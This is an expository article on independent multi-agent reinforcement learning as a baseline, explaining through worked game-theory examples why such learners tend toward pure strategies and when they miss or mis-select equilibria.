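# Independent multi-agent reinforcement learning as a baseline: why it tends toward pure strategies and when it misses equilibria

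## What is an independent learner, and what would it mean for one to find an equilibrium?

Independent learning is the simplest form of multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent runs an algorithm designed for a single learner and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. Researchers mostly use the method as a baseline for judging more elaborate methods. Training often ends with every agent repeating one fixed action, which works well in many games but fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses.

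A reinforcement learning agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best. It has to adjust its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward over the long run. For a single agent that can observe everything relevant in a fixed environment, at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in a given situation. With several agents, the best policy for one depends on the policies of the others, so even stating the goal is harder.

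### Ignoring the other agents

The term "independent learner" comes from Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), which distinguishes it from a joint-action learner. An independent learner records only its own actions and the rewards that follow. A joint-action learner records every agent's actions. It keeps a value for each combination of actions and counts how often each other agent has chosen each action, then uses those counts to work out the value of its own actions. With two agents and two actions each, an independent learner stores two values, while a joint-action learner stores four, plus the counts. The definition has barely changed since then, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still describes an independent learner as one that ignores the other agents and doesn't try to predict them.

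Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used independent learners as a benchmark before they had that name, calling them independent agents. The agents were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid, and Tan compared hunters that learned alone with hunters that shared observations, experience or learned policies. When a capture required two hunters, the independent ones did clearly worse. Tan attributed this to the fact that "they ignore each other", since a hunter could not tell whether its partner was close by or far away.

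A learner is independent if its learning rule uses only its own observations, actions and rewards, even if those observations include another agent. Some of Tan's "cooperative" hunters are therefore also independent learners by the 1998 definition, because they only observed their partner's position and ran ordinary Q-learning on the larger observation.

### The two update rules

Most of the evidence concerns two families of algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and mostly plays the one with the highest estimate. After each step the agent applies

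Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the situation it landed in. Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the total future reward from taking a in s. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In a repeated game with a single situation, the rule simplifies to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ]. If the estimate for an action is 4, the reward is 10 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 4.6.

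The agent must also try actions that look inferior, or it would never correct a bad early estimate. One common scheme, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the top-rated action otherwise. Another, Boltzmann exploration, chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where the temperature T controls how random the choice is. Murphy (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning* in which two actions have estimated values of 4.9 and 5.1. Boltzmann exploration with T = 1 picks the higher-rated action 55% of the time, while ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 picks it 95% of the time, as it would if the estimates were 1 and 9.

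A policy gradient method skips the ranking of actions and adjusts their probabilities directly. Agent i's update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α A ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

where θᵢ stands for the adjustable parameters of the agent's policy (the weights of a neural network, say) and πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that this policy gives to action aᵢ after observation oᵢ. The gradient ∇ log πᵢ is the direction in which to nudge the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the agent expected on average. An action that did better than expected becomes more probable, and one that did worse becomes less probable. Many versions train a second estimator, the critic, to supply the expectation.

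The best-known independent version is independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), which limits how much there is to gain from changing the action probabilities in any one update. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), each agent has its own policy and critic and receives only its own observation and reward. Working baselines also tend to add features to the basic algorithm. The independent actor-critic in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) gives each agent a separate network and optimiser, and it includes an entropy term with weight 0.01, a small bonus for keeping the policy random. This is a form of regularisation, which adds a term that rewards a policy for staying random or close to a reference policy. So even a baseline that looks plain may mildly push agents away from fixed actions.

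Neither update rule has a variable for the other agents. The other agents affect the learner only through the rewards it receives and the situations it encounters.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

A payoff matrix lists what each player earns for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

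| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The coordination game that Claus and Boutilier used is a common-payoff game, in which both players receive the same reward.

| | Column: action 0 | Column: action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: action 0** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
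| **Row: action 1** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Larger problems have multiple states. In a Markov game, the rewards and the next state depend on what all the agents do, and a policy has to specify how an agent acts in every state.

A pure strategy always picks the same action in a given situation, while a mixed strategy picks at random among several actions with fixed probabilities. A best response is a policy that earns an agent as much as possible given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

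Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four cells one player would do better by showing the other side. In its only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability one half. The coordination game has two pure equilibria, one in each cell that pays 10. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose between the two actions at random with equal odds. They then match half the time and earn 5 on average, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because either action earns an average of 5 against a partner who chooses this way.

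The pure equilibria of the coordination game are strict, meaning that every player has exactly one best response. A player who leaves drops from 10 to 0. A mixed equilibrium can never be strict. A player who randomises between two actions at equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, or the player would drop the worse one, so playing either action all the time would be just as good. In matching pennies, every strategy earns zero on average against an opponent who shows heads half the time, so a player at the equilibrium has no incentive to leave or to stay.

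Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a player always has a pure best response, even in a game whose equilibrium is mixed. A player's expected reward is a weighted average of the expected rewards of its individual actions, so randomising can't do better than always choosing the best action. An algorithm that only looks for a best response therefore never needs to randomise. An equilibrium may still require randomising, because the other player would otherwise have a reason to change its strategy.

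### What a finished run may have achieved

When people say that a multi-agent run "converged", they can mean several things. The weakest is that the run settled, meaning the policies stopped changing. This is little evidence of an equilibrium, because a shrinking learning rate will eventually stop almost any policy from changing. In matching pennies, for example, both players can settle on heads even though Column then loses every round and would win by switching to tails.

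A stronger claim is that the run settled on an equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium may still be a poor one. In the coordination game, a pair can settle on an equilibrium with a payoff of 10 or one with a payoff of 5. Garrido-Merchán uses the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Each pure equilibrium gives one partner 2 and the other 1, while the mixed equilibrium gives each of them two thirds. Because equilibrium payoffs can differ this much within one game, he concludes that reaching equilibrium is not a claim about performance.

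The meaning of a "good" equilibrium depends on the game. In a common-payoff game, it is one with the highest shared reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, no equilibrium is better than another, since all of them give a player the same expected payoff. In other games, someone has to choose a criterion. In the prisoner's dilemma with Garrido-Merchán's payoffs, the only equilibrium gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

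A claim that agents find an equilibrium should also specify whether it refers to the last iterate, which is the set of policies they hold when training ends, or to the time average of their policies over training. Suppose both players of matching pennies show heads in odd rounds and tails in even ones. After an even number of rounds, each has shown heads half the time, so their average strategies are the equilibrium strategies. But both have played a pure strategy in every round, and Row, who wins when the pennies match, has won each time.

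Some classic guarantees cover only the average of the policies produced during training. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly takes a best response to the others' past behaviour. Murphy notes that in finite two-player zero-sum games, the average of the resulting policies approaches an equilibrium. That guarantee does not apply to the last iterate, which is the policy someone gets when they train a network and deploy the final version.

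### Measuring the distance to equilibrium

Exploitability is the amount that agents could gain, on average, by switching to a best response while the others stay put. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. For a two-player zero-sum game Murphy writes it as

exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

where J is player 1's expected reward, the maximum runs over every policy π₁′ that player 1 might use instead, and the minimum runs over every alternative π₂′ for player 2.

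If both players in matching pennies always choose heads, Row wins every round and gets 1, the most it can get against heads. If Column switched to tails, Row's payoff would fall to −1. The exploitability is therefore ½ [1 − (−1)] = 1. The players' average possible gain from switching is also 1, because Row can gain 0 and Column can gain 2 by going from −1 to 1.

If Row shows heads with probability p and Column with probability q, the formula becomes ½ ( |2p − 1| + |2q − 1| ). It equals zero at p = q = 0.5 and 0.2 at p = q = 0.6. Every pair of pure strategies scores 1, the maximum. Learners that end on fixed actions in this game are therefore as exploitable as possible, even if their learning curves look stable.

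Some papers report NashConv, which adds up the gains instead of averaging them, so its value in the heads-heads case is 2. A score of zero means that the players are at an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. In the coordination game, the coin-tossing pair scores zero while earning half of what it could.

### Self-play and centralised critics

Much of the evidence relevant to independent learners comes from two related set-ups, which Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) treat separately in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In self-play, copies of one learner, usually one network, control all the players. For example, a chess program can swap the two sides in the description of the board so that the same network plays both White and Black.

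In self-play, as in independent learning, the learner treats its opponent as part of the environment. But both players use the same policy, which can rule out some equilibria. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and in each pure equilibrium one swerves while the other goes straight. A single network with no information about which car it is driving must give both drivers the same probabilities, so it can represent only the mixed equilibrium. Two separate independent learners can represent the pure equilibria too.

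Sharing can also change how fast agents learn without changing how well they eventually perform. Tan's hunters learned faster when they all updated one policy, but ended up performing about as well as hunters with separate policies.

A centralised critic is a value estimator that receives all agents' information during training. The policies still act on local observations, so after training the agents look just like independent learners. Their learning signal is different because the critic can account for what the other agents observed or did when it evaluates an action. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation, uses a centralised critic, and IPPO is its counterpart without the shared information.

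### Why it is the usual baseline

Independent learning is appealing largely for practical reasons. Anyone with working single-agent code can run one copy per agent, without communication between the copies or a model of the opponents. Claus and Boutilier considered the approach appropriate when an agent is unaware of the others, cannot identify their actions, or has no reason to think they act strategically. They added that an agent may also ignore such information even when it is available.

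Independent learning also scales better with the number of agents. For ten agents with five actions each, a table of joint-action values would need 9,765,625 entries per state, while ten independent learners need fifty in total.

The baseline is also not always easy to beat. In *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026) used a predator-prey grid much like Tan's and found that fully independent Q-learning frequently outperformed a centralised version, even when the agents could observe everything. Its weakness is that each agent treats the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that this assumption is exactly right when the other agents' policies are frozen, but during training those policies are changing too.

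## What goes wrong when the environment is itself learning?

With the other agents' policies frozen, an agent has an ordinary single-agent problem, which Garrido-Merchán writes out as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single-agent environment, in which the current state and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each next state. The construction averages over whatever the other agents might do:

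Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "everyone except agent i". a₋ᵢ is one combination of the others' actions, π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that they choose it in state s, and the sums run over all such combinations. On the right, P and Rᵢ are the fixed rules of the game. On the left, Pᵢ and rᵢ are the transition and reward functions that agent i experiences, which average over the others' actions. The best policy for this averaged problem is a best response to the others' policies.

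Because π₋ᵢ appears in both formulas, both functions change whenever another agent updates its policy, which is called non-stationarity. Suppose a door opens only if two robots push it together. A robot that pushes gets through half the time if its partner pushes with probability 0.5, and 90% of the time if its partner pushes with probability 0.9, even though the door hasn't changed. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, an agent's expected return can change even while its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same.

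### One action, five different values

In the coordination game, a match pays 10. Suppose Column starts by playing action 0 half the time and gradually plays it more often, spending ten rounds at each new frequency. Row plays action 0 every round, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an initial estimate of 5.

| Column's probability of action 0 | True value of action 0 to Row | Row's average estimate after ten rounds | True value of action 1 to Row |
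|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 60% | 6 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 70% | 7 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 80% | 8 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 8.5 | 1 |

Row's estimate for action 0 lags the true value by about half a point, which does little harm. The estimate for action 1 is a bigger problem because Row never tries that action. If that estimate also started at 5, it is still 5 at the end, when the action is worth 1. Exploration would correct it only slowly, since an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 tries the lower-rated of two actions about once every twenty rounds.

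A partner's learning can also reverse which action is better. In a three-action game that Garrido-Merchán works through, both agents earn 10 if both choose action 0 and 4 if both choose action 2. They lose 20 if one picks action 0 and the other action 1, and action 2 earns nothing unless both choose it. Against a partner who picks at random, action 0 earns −3.33 on average and action 2 earns 1.33, so a learner that avoids action 0 early on is right to do so against that partner. If the partner instead picks action 0 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly, action 0 earns 8 on average and action 2 only 0.2.

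### The assumption that fails

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges to the correct values for a single agent, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof also assumes a fixed Markov decision process, in which the reward and next state that follow action a in state s always come from the same probability distributions. This assumption fails when other agents are also learning.

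In a fixed environment, the correct values stay the same, and each update moves the estimates towards them on average. When other agents are learning too, the correct values change, and the shrinking learning rate makes the estimates slow to follow. With a rate of 1/n on the nth try, an estimate is the plain average of every reward so far. If Row plays action 0 for 100 rounds against a partner at 50% and 100 more against a partner at 90%, its estimate will average 7, although the action is now worth 9. A constant rate of 0.1 would bring the estimate to 9 on average, but each new reward would keep shifting it noticeably. It is therefore hard to get an estimate that both settles and keeps up with the partner while the partner is still changing.

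Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011) proved in *The World of Independent Learners Is Not Markovian* that, under certain formal conditions, a learning partner makes an agent's environment non-Markovian. This is a stronger result than showing that the environment changes. An environment is Markovian if the current state and action predict what happens next as well as the full history does. A changing environment can still be Markovian if the state includes a clock. For instance, if Column became more reliable on a fixed timetable, Row could predict its rewards from the round number. But a learning partner doesn't follow a fixed timetable. Its policy depends on its past rewards, which depend partly on what the agent itself did.

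The coordination game shows the effect. Suppose Column is an ε-greedy Q-learner with ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimate of 5 for each action. If both players happen to choose action 0, Column's estimate for it rises to 5.5, and in the next round Column plays action 0 with probability 0.95. If both happen to choose action 1, Column plays action 0 with probability 0.05. The game has only one state, and the round number is the same in both cases, yet action 0 is now worth 9.5 to Row in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Row would need to know Column's estimates to tell the cases apart, and an independent learner cannot observe them.

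### Experience with partners that no longer exist

Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network, makes the problem worse. The agent stores its experiences in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them, which stabilizes training and lets it reuse each experience many times. Old experiences remain accurate for a single agent in a fixed environment, but an independent learner's stored rewards reflect the policies that the other agents had at the time. If half of Row's buffer dates from when Column matched 50% of the time and half from when it matched 90%, the stored rewards for action 0 average 7. That is the correct value against a partner who matches 70% of the time, although Column may never have matched at that rate.

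*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) tested two remedies. One weights each stored experience by the probability that the other agents would act that way now, divided by the probability when it was stored. Suppose Column matched half the time when Row stored its rounds, and now matches 90% of the time. A stored match gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a stored mismatch gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the weighted average reward is 9, which is correct for Column's current behavior. But the method requires the other agents' action probabilities, which an independent learner doesn't have.

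The other remedy adds the training iteration and current exploration rate to each observation as a "fingerprint", which is essentially a timestamp. A timestamp can't make the environment Markovian in general, but it can work for a replay buffer. The buffer only contains experience generated by policies from one training run, so the network only has to distinguish when in that run each experience occurred.

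Foerster and colleagues tested both remedies on small battles in the video game StarCraft, in which three or five marines, each controlled by its own agent, fought an equal number controlled by the game's built-in AI. Fingerprints greatly improved networks that saw only the current observation, and reweighting improved them slightly. Recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier in the battle, gained less, and in the three-marine battles they gained nothing from either remedy. Foerster and colleagues argue that this is because a recurrent network can already tell roughly how old an experience is, since one in which teammates move erratically probably comes from early in training.

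The same experiment shows that stale data can be better than no stored data. Agents with an ordinary, uncorrected replay buffer outperformed agents without one in every setting. The agents without a buffer adapted too closely to their latest behaviour once exploration became rare, and their values for seldom-visited situations still went out of date.

### Learning in turns

The simplest remedy is to let only one agent learn at a time. *Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents that share a reward, using a method called MA2QL. In ordinary independent Q-learning, all the agents act and then all of them update. MA2QL swaps two lines of that code so that all the agents still act but take turns updating.

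During turn k, the other agents' policies stay fixed, so the learning agent has a fixed transition function Pᵢᵏ and a fixed reward function rᵢᵏ. In its idealised form the update is

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← rᵢᵏ(s, aᵢ) + γ Σ Pᵢᵏ(s′ | s, aᵢ) max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′)

where the sum runs over next states s′. In practice the agent doesn't know these functions and runs ordinary Q-learning on samples.

The convergence argument relies on the shared reward. If one agent improves its policy while the others keep theirs fixed, everyone's return rises or stays the same. When no agent can raise the return further by changing only its own policy, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Su and colleagues prove that MA2QL reaches one if each agent gets close enough to the correct values during its turn and has a single best action in every state. Such an equilibrium is strict, and therefore pure, but it may not be the best one.

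The bound on how many updates each MA2QL turn requires is 73 for a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed error of 0.1. But a single update per turn was enough in a randomly generated game with 30 states, three agents and five actions each. MA2QL converged there in under 100 steps and came close to the best possible return, while independent Q-learning took about 2,000 steps and ended with a lower return. Both methods used the same number of samples and updates.

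The first version of *MA2QL* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) also includes a one-state game with three actions, in which the best pair of actions has a payoff of 11. If only one agent switches to another action, the payoff falls to 0 or −30, depending on the new action. MA2QL found the best pair, while independent Q-learners settled on a safer pair, which they valued at about 6.9.

On larger tasks, MA2QL's advantage over independent Q-learning depends on difficulty. The two methods did equally well on some standard navigation tasks. When Su and colleagues made these tasks harder by adding agents, enlarging the space and making rewards rarer, MA2QL finished ahead, although independent Q-learning improved faster early on in two of the three tasks. These comparisons used settings tuned for independent Q-learning, so poor tuning of the baseline is unlikely to explain the gap.

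The theorem applies only when values are stored in a table. The neural-network version also learns from experiences from earlier turns, which it keeps in a replay buffer. Su and colleagues show that the resulting error in a learning target is at most (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) times the largest reward times the distance between the others' current policies and their average policies in the buffer. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 101, so even slightly outdated data could cause a large error in the worst case. Taking turns should reduce that distance, since only one agent changes its policy at a time.

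The agents also have to agree on whose turn it is. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a central entity to coordinate the order, which is a drawback for a method whose appeal is that it needs no coordination. A looser alternative gives agents different step sizes, so that slow learners barely change while fast ones adapt to them.

### Where the diagnosis stops

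A proof of convergence no longer applies when the environment is non-stationary, but learning may still succeed. Independent Q-learning did converge in Su and colleagues' 30-state game, though more slowly and to a worse result. They suspect that it is guaranteed to converge under some conditions, which nobody yet understands well. If the other agents change slowly enough, a learner can keep up with them, as Row roughly did with action 0.

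Some simultaneous learners do have convergence guarantees. Independent policy-gradient methods provably reach Nash equilibria in Markov potential games, as *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) recounts. In these games, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function of all the policies changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. The simplest example is the shared return in a common-payoff game. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) covers games in which each player's state responds only to its own actions, so other players' learning changes its rewards but not its transitions. All players update at every step instead of taking turns, and their final policies converge to an approximate equilibrium if the game also meets a stability condition.

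Non-stationarity also disappears if all the policies settle, because Pᵢ and rᵢ then stop changing. Each agent then has the fixed problem that the single-agent proof requires. If the agents keep exploring and their learning rates haven't shrunk too far, their estimates will approach the correct values. Any agent whose policy is not a best response should then discover a better action and change its policy. So policies that stay the same under continued learning are probably close to an equilibrium, apart from the effect of exploration.

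But in games with no pure equilibrium, deterministic learners never settle, even when they take turns learning. In matching pennies, suppose Column is showing heads when Row's turn comes. Row learns to show heads, Column then learns to show tails, Row switches to tails, and Column switches back to heads, which restarts the cycle. Each player faces a stationary problem during its turn and solves it correctly, but the pair never reaches the mixed equilibrium.

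## Why does each agent's policy drift toward a single action?

In that cycle, each player learns a pure strategy on every turn. This follows from how an agent's expected reward depends on its own probabilities. Suppose Column shows heads 60% of the time. Heads then earns Row 0.2 on average and tails earns −0.2, so if Row shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is

0.2p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.2

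This is a straight line in p, and its highest point is at p = 1. Payoffs have the same form in any game with a finite number of actions. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, write it as

uᵢ(x) = Σ xᵢ(a) uᵢ(a; x₋ᵢ)

where xᵢ(a) is the probability that agent i gives to action a, and uᵢ(a; x₋ᵢ) is what that action earns against the others' strategies x₋ᵢ. The second factor doesn't contain the agent's own probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from a worse action to a better one therefore gains the same amount at 50% as at 98%, and there is no point at which it pays to stop.

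The line is flat only if Column shows heads exactly half the time, in which case every p earns zero. If Column shows heads 50.1% of the time, always playing heads earns Row 0.002 and is Row's only best response. Mixing therefore earns as much as the best pure action only when the opponent is exactly balanced, which a learning opponent rarely is.

### What a greedy Q-learner can represent

A greedy Q-learner plays the action with the highest estimated value, so its policy is pure unless two actions tie for the highest. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that some value-based algorithms cannot express a random policy, so they cannot play rock-paper-scissors well.

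Such a learner can only approximate mixing by switching back and forth between actions. Suppose Row plays matching pennies with a learning rate of 0.1 and both estimates at zero. Row shows heads and wins, which raises the estimate for heads to 0.1. It shows heads again and loses, which lowers the estimate to −0.01. Tails, still at zero, now has the higher estimate, so Row switches. Over many rounds Row may show heads about half the time, but anyone who knew its estimates could predict every move.

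Boltzmann exploration produces a mixed policy, but it ties the probabilities to the estimated values. The actions played at a mixed equilibrium all have the same expected payoff, so a Boltzmann learner with accurate estimates would play them equally often. Equal probabilities are correct in matching pennies, but to play a 75–25 equilibrium, the learner would have to estimate one action's value as higher than the other's by about 1.1 times the temperature.

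### How fast the better action takes over

A policy-gradient learner can represent any mixture, but a lasting difference in payoff will push it away from one. The usual policy for such a learner is a softmax, which gives action a a probability proportional to exp(θ(a)), where θ(a) is an adjustable score. The simplest case to analyse is natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change, instead of by how much the parameters change. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, describe it as the prototype for PPO and similar methods. With one state and exact knowledge of the rewards, the update just adds each action's reward to its score:

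θ(a) ← θ(a) + η r(a)

where η is the step size. If there are two actions and the first has probability p, the difference between the scores is the log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)). Every step raises L by η times Δ, the amount by which the first action out-earns the second. In continuous time,

dL/dt = Δ, or equivalently dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

The second form is the two-action case of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a strategy spreads through a population when it earns more than the average.

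An even split has log-odds of 0, and a 99% preference has log-odds of ln 99, or about 4.6. If the better action leads by 0.1, the policy takes 4.6/0.1 = 46 time units to move from an even split to a 99% preference. Ordinary policy gradient moves the same softmax policy in the same direction, but the log-odds grow at the rate 2p(1 − p)Δ, which falls towards zero as the policy approaches certainty.

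| Probability of the better action, starting from 50% | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 time units | 66 |
| 99% | 46 | 541 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 5,064 |

The size of the lead affects only how fast the policy drifts. With a lead of 0.001, natural policy gradient would still reach 99%, but in 4,600 time units instead of the 46 it takes with a lead of 0.1.

When the other agents are also learning, Δ varies, and L equals its starting value plus the sum of all past leads. The policy stays mixed only while leads in one direction roughly cancel those in the other. They may cancel in matching pennies, because Column has a reason to reverse any lead Row exploits. In the coordination game they don't, since a partner who leans towards action 0 makes that action better for Row, and Row's shift towards it makes it better for the partner.

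### Drift when the actions are equally good

Random sampling can produce a pure policy even when neither action is better. A rule named after the economist John Cross shows this most clearly. After playing action a and receiving a reward r between 0 and 1, the agent moves the probability of a part of the way to 1 and shrinks the probability of every other action b in proportion:

p(a) ← p(a) + α r [1 − p(a)]

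p(b) ← p(b) − α r p(b)

Take two actions with average rewards r₁ and r₂, and let p be the probability of the first. With probability p the agent plays the first action, and p rises by αr₁(1 − p) on average. With probability 1 − p it plays the second, and p falls by αr₂p on average. The expected change is

p · αr₁(1 − p) − (1 − p) · αr₂p = αp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

This is the replicator equation again, multiplied by the learning rate. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) proves the connection for a closely related learning rule by making the steps so small and frequent that learning becomes continuous.

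If the two actions are equally good, the expected change in each action's probability is zero. Each probability is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. The same is true of more than two equally good actions.

But p still moves. With α = 0.1 and a reward of 1 every time, an agent at p = 0.5 goes to either 0.55 or 0.45. At 0.55 it is more likely to play the first action again, but that would raise p by only 0.045, while playing the second would lower it by 0.055, so the expected change is zero. p stops moving only at 0 and 1, where the agent always plays an action that already has probability 1.

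A martingale confined between 0 and 1 must converge, and p can't converge to a value from which it keeps jumping, so it ends at 0 or 1. If q is the chance that it ends at 1, its average final value is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. The average of a martingale never changes, so q equals the starting value of p. In 80% of runs, an agent that begins at 80–20 between two equally good actions will end up playing only the first, and in the rest it will end up playing only the second.

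The time this drift takes is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate α. If p is the probability of one of two actions, p(1 − p) is zero for a pure policy. With a reward of 1 every time, its average value is multiplied by 1 − α² each round, so it falls to a hundredth of its starting value in about 460 rounds at α = 0.1 and about 46,000 at α = 0.01. The effect of a payoff difference is proportional to α, so it dominates when steps are small, which is why the drift disappears in Börgers and Sarin's continuous limit.

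Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) prove the result for rewards of 0 or 1 in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, where the rule divides a fund between two traders. The result holds only if the learning rate does not shrink too quickly. If the rate is 1/(n + 1) in round n, the steps become too small for p to reach 0 or 1, and the learner settles on a random mixture. A policy may therefore still be mixed at the end of a run because of its learning-rate schedule.

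Cauvin and colleagues show that noise has a similar effect in every finite game. They study a family of rules, the best known being the replicator equation, in which each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned and favours the actions with the highest totals. When random shocks disturb the totals, however weakly, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. Without noise this can fail, as in matching pennies, where the players circle the mixed equilibrium at a constant distance. With two actions, a rough intuition is that noise makes the log-odds wander, and the policy is nearly pure when they are far from zero in either direction.

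This also depends on payoffs being linear. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) compares zero-sum games whose payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy with games such as Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and each firm's profit peaks at an intermediate quantity. Noise pushed play towards the extremes in the linear games but left it concentrated around the equilibrium in the Cournot-type games.

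### Committing to the worse action

Noise can also make an agent settle permanently on the worse of two actions. For Cross's rule with a constant learning rate α, Lamberton and colleagues show that the probability of this is at least (1 − x) raised to the power 1/(sα), where x is the initial probability of choosing the better action and s is the probability that the worse one succeeds. With x = 0.5 and s = 0.5, this bound is about 6% for α = 0.5 and about one in a million for α = 0.1. The true probability is higher, because the bound counts only the runs in which the agent never tries the better action, but it goes to zero as α does.

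Mei and colleagues find the same weakness in natural policy gradient when the agent learns from the actions it samples. The agent doesn't know every reward, so it adds η r(a)/π(a) only to the score of the action it played. Dividing by the probability π(a) makes the update correct on average. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0.5, η is 1 and the agent starts at 50–50. If it plays the worse action first, that action's probability rises to 73%. Playing it a second time raises the probability to 84%, and a third time to 91%. In 31% of runs, the agent plays the worse action all three times.

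A single draw of the better action would more than reverse the drift toward the worse one, because dividing by its small probability makes the update very large. But each time the agent repeats the worse action, it becomes less likely to draw the better one, and in some runs it never does. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy has a positive chance of converging to any action, however poor. The rewards in their analysis contain no noise, so the only randomness comes from the agent's own choice of actions.

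Ordinary policy gradient avoids this problem because it lowers the neglected action's probability more slowly while the agent repeats the other one. Mei and colleagues measure this speed with the "committal rate". If the probability falls as 1/n after n repetitions, the expected number of further tries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the agent keeps coming back to the neglected action. If it falls as 1/n² or faster, the sum is finite and the agent may never come back. However, Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm with no outside information about which action is best must either improve at a rate no better than 1/t or risk converging to the wrong action.

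Economists had already encountered the same problem in games. Erev and Roth popularised a model of human learning in which an agent adds each reward to a running total for the action it played, then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their totals. Brian Arthur's version rescales the totals to sum to nC in round n, where C is a constant, and a small C means that each reward changes the probabilities more. *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2003) compares the two rules in a game that should be easy to learn, where each player has one action that gives a reward of 2 and another that gives 1, whatever the other player does.

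| Learning rule | Probability of the neglected action after n repetitions of the other | Can it end on the worse action? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross, constant learning rate | falls exponentially | yes |
| Natural policy gradient, sampled actions | falls exponentially | yes |
| Arthur, C = ½, repeated action pays 1 | falls as 1/n² | yes |
| Erev–Roth | falls as 1/n | no |
| Ordinary policy gradient, sampled actions | falls as 1/n | no |

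With C below 1, Arthur's rule has a positive chance of ending with at least one player always taking the action with payoff 1. That pure profile is not an equilibrium, since the player could double its payoff by switching. Posch (1997) shows this in *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games*, which also shows that the rule cannot end on a non-equilibrium pure profile in two-by-two games if C is larger than every payoff. Börgers and Sarin had found that rules with a constant step size can also end on such a profile. Hopkins and Posch prove that the Erev–Roth rule cannot do so in any finite game, provided that rewards are positive and every action starts with positive probability.

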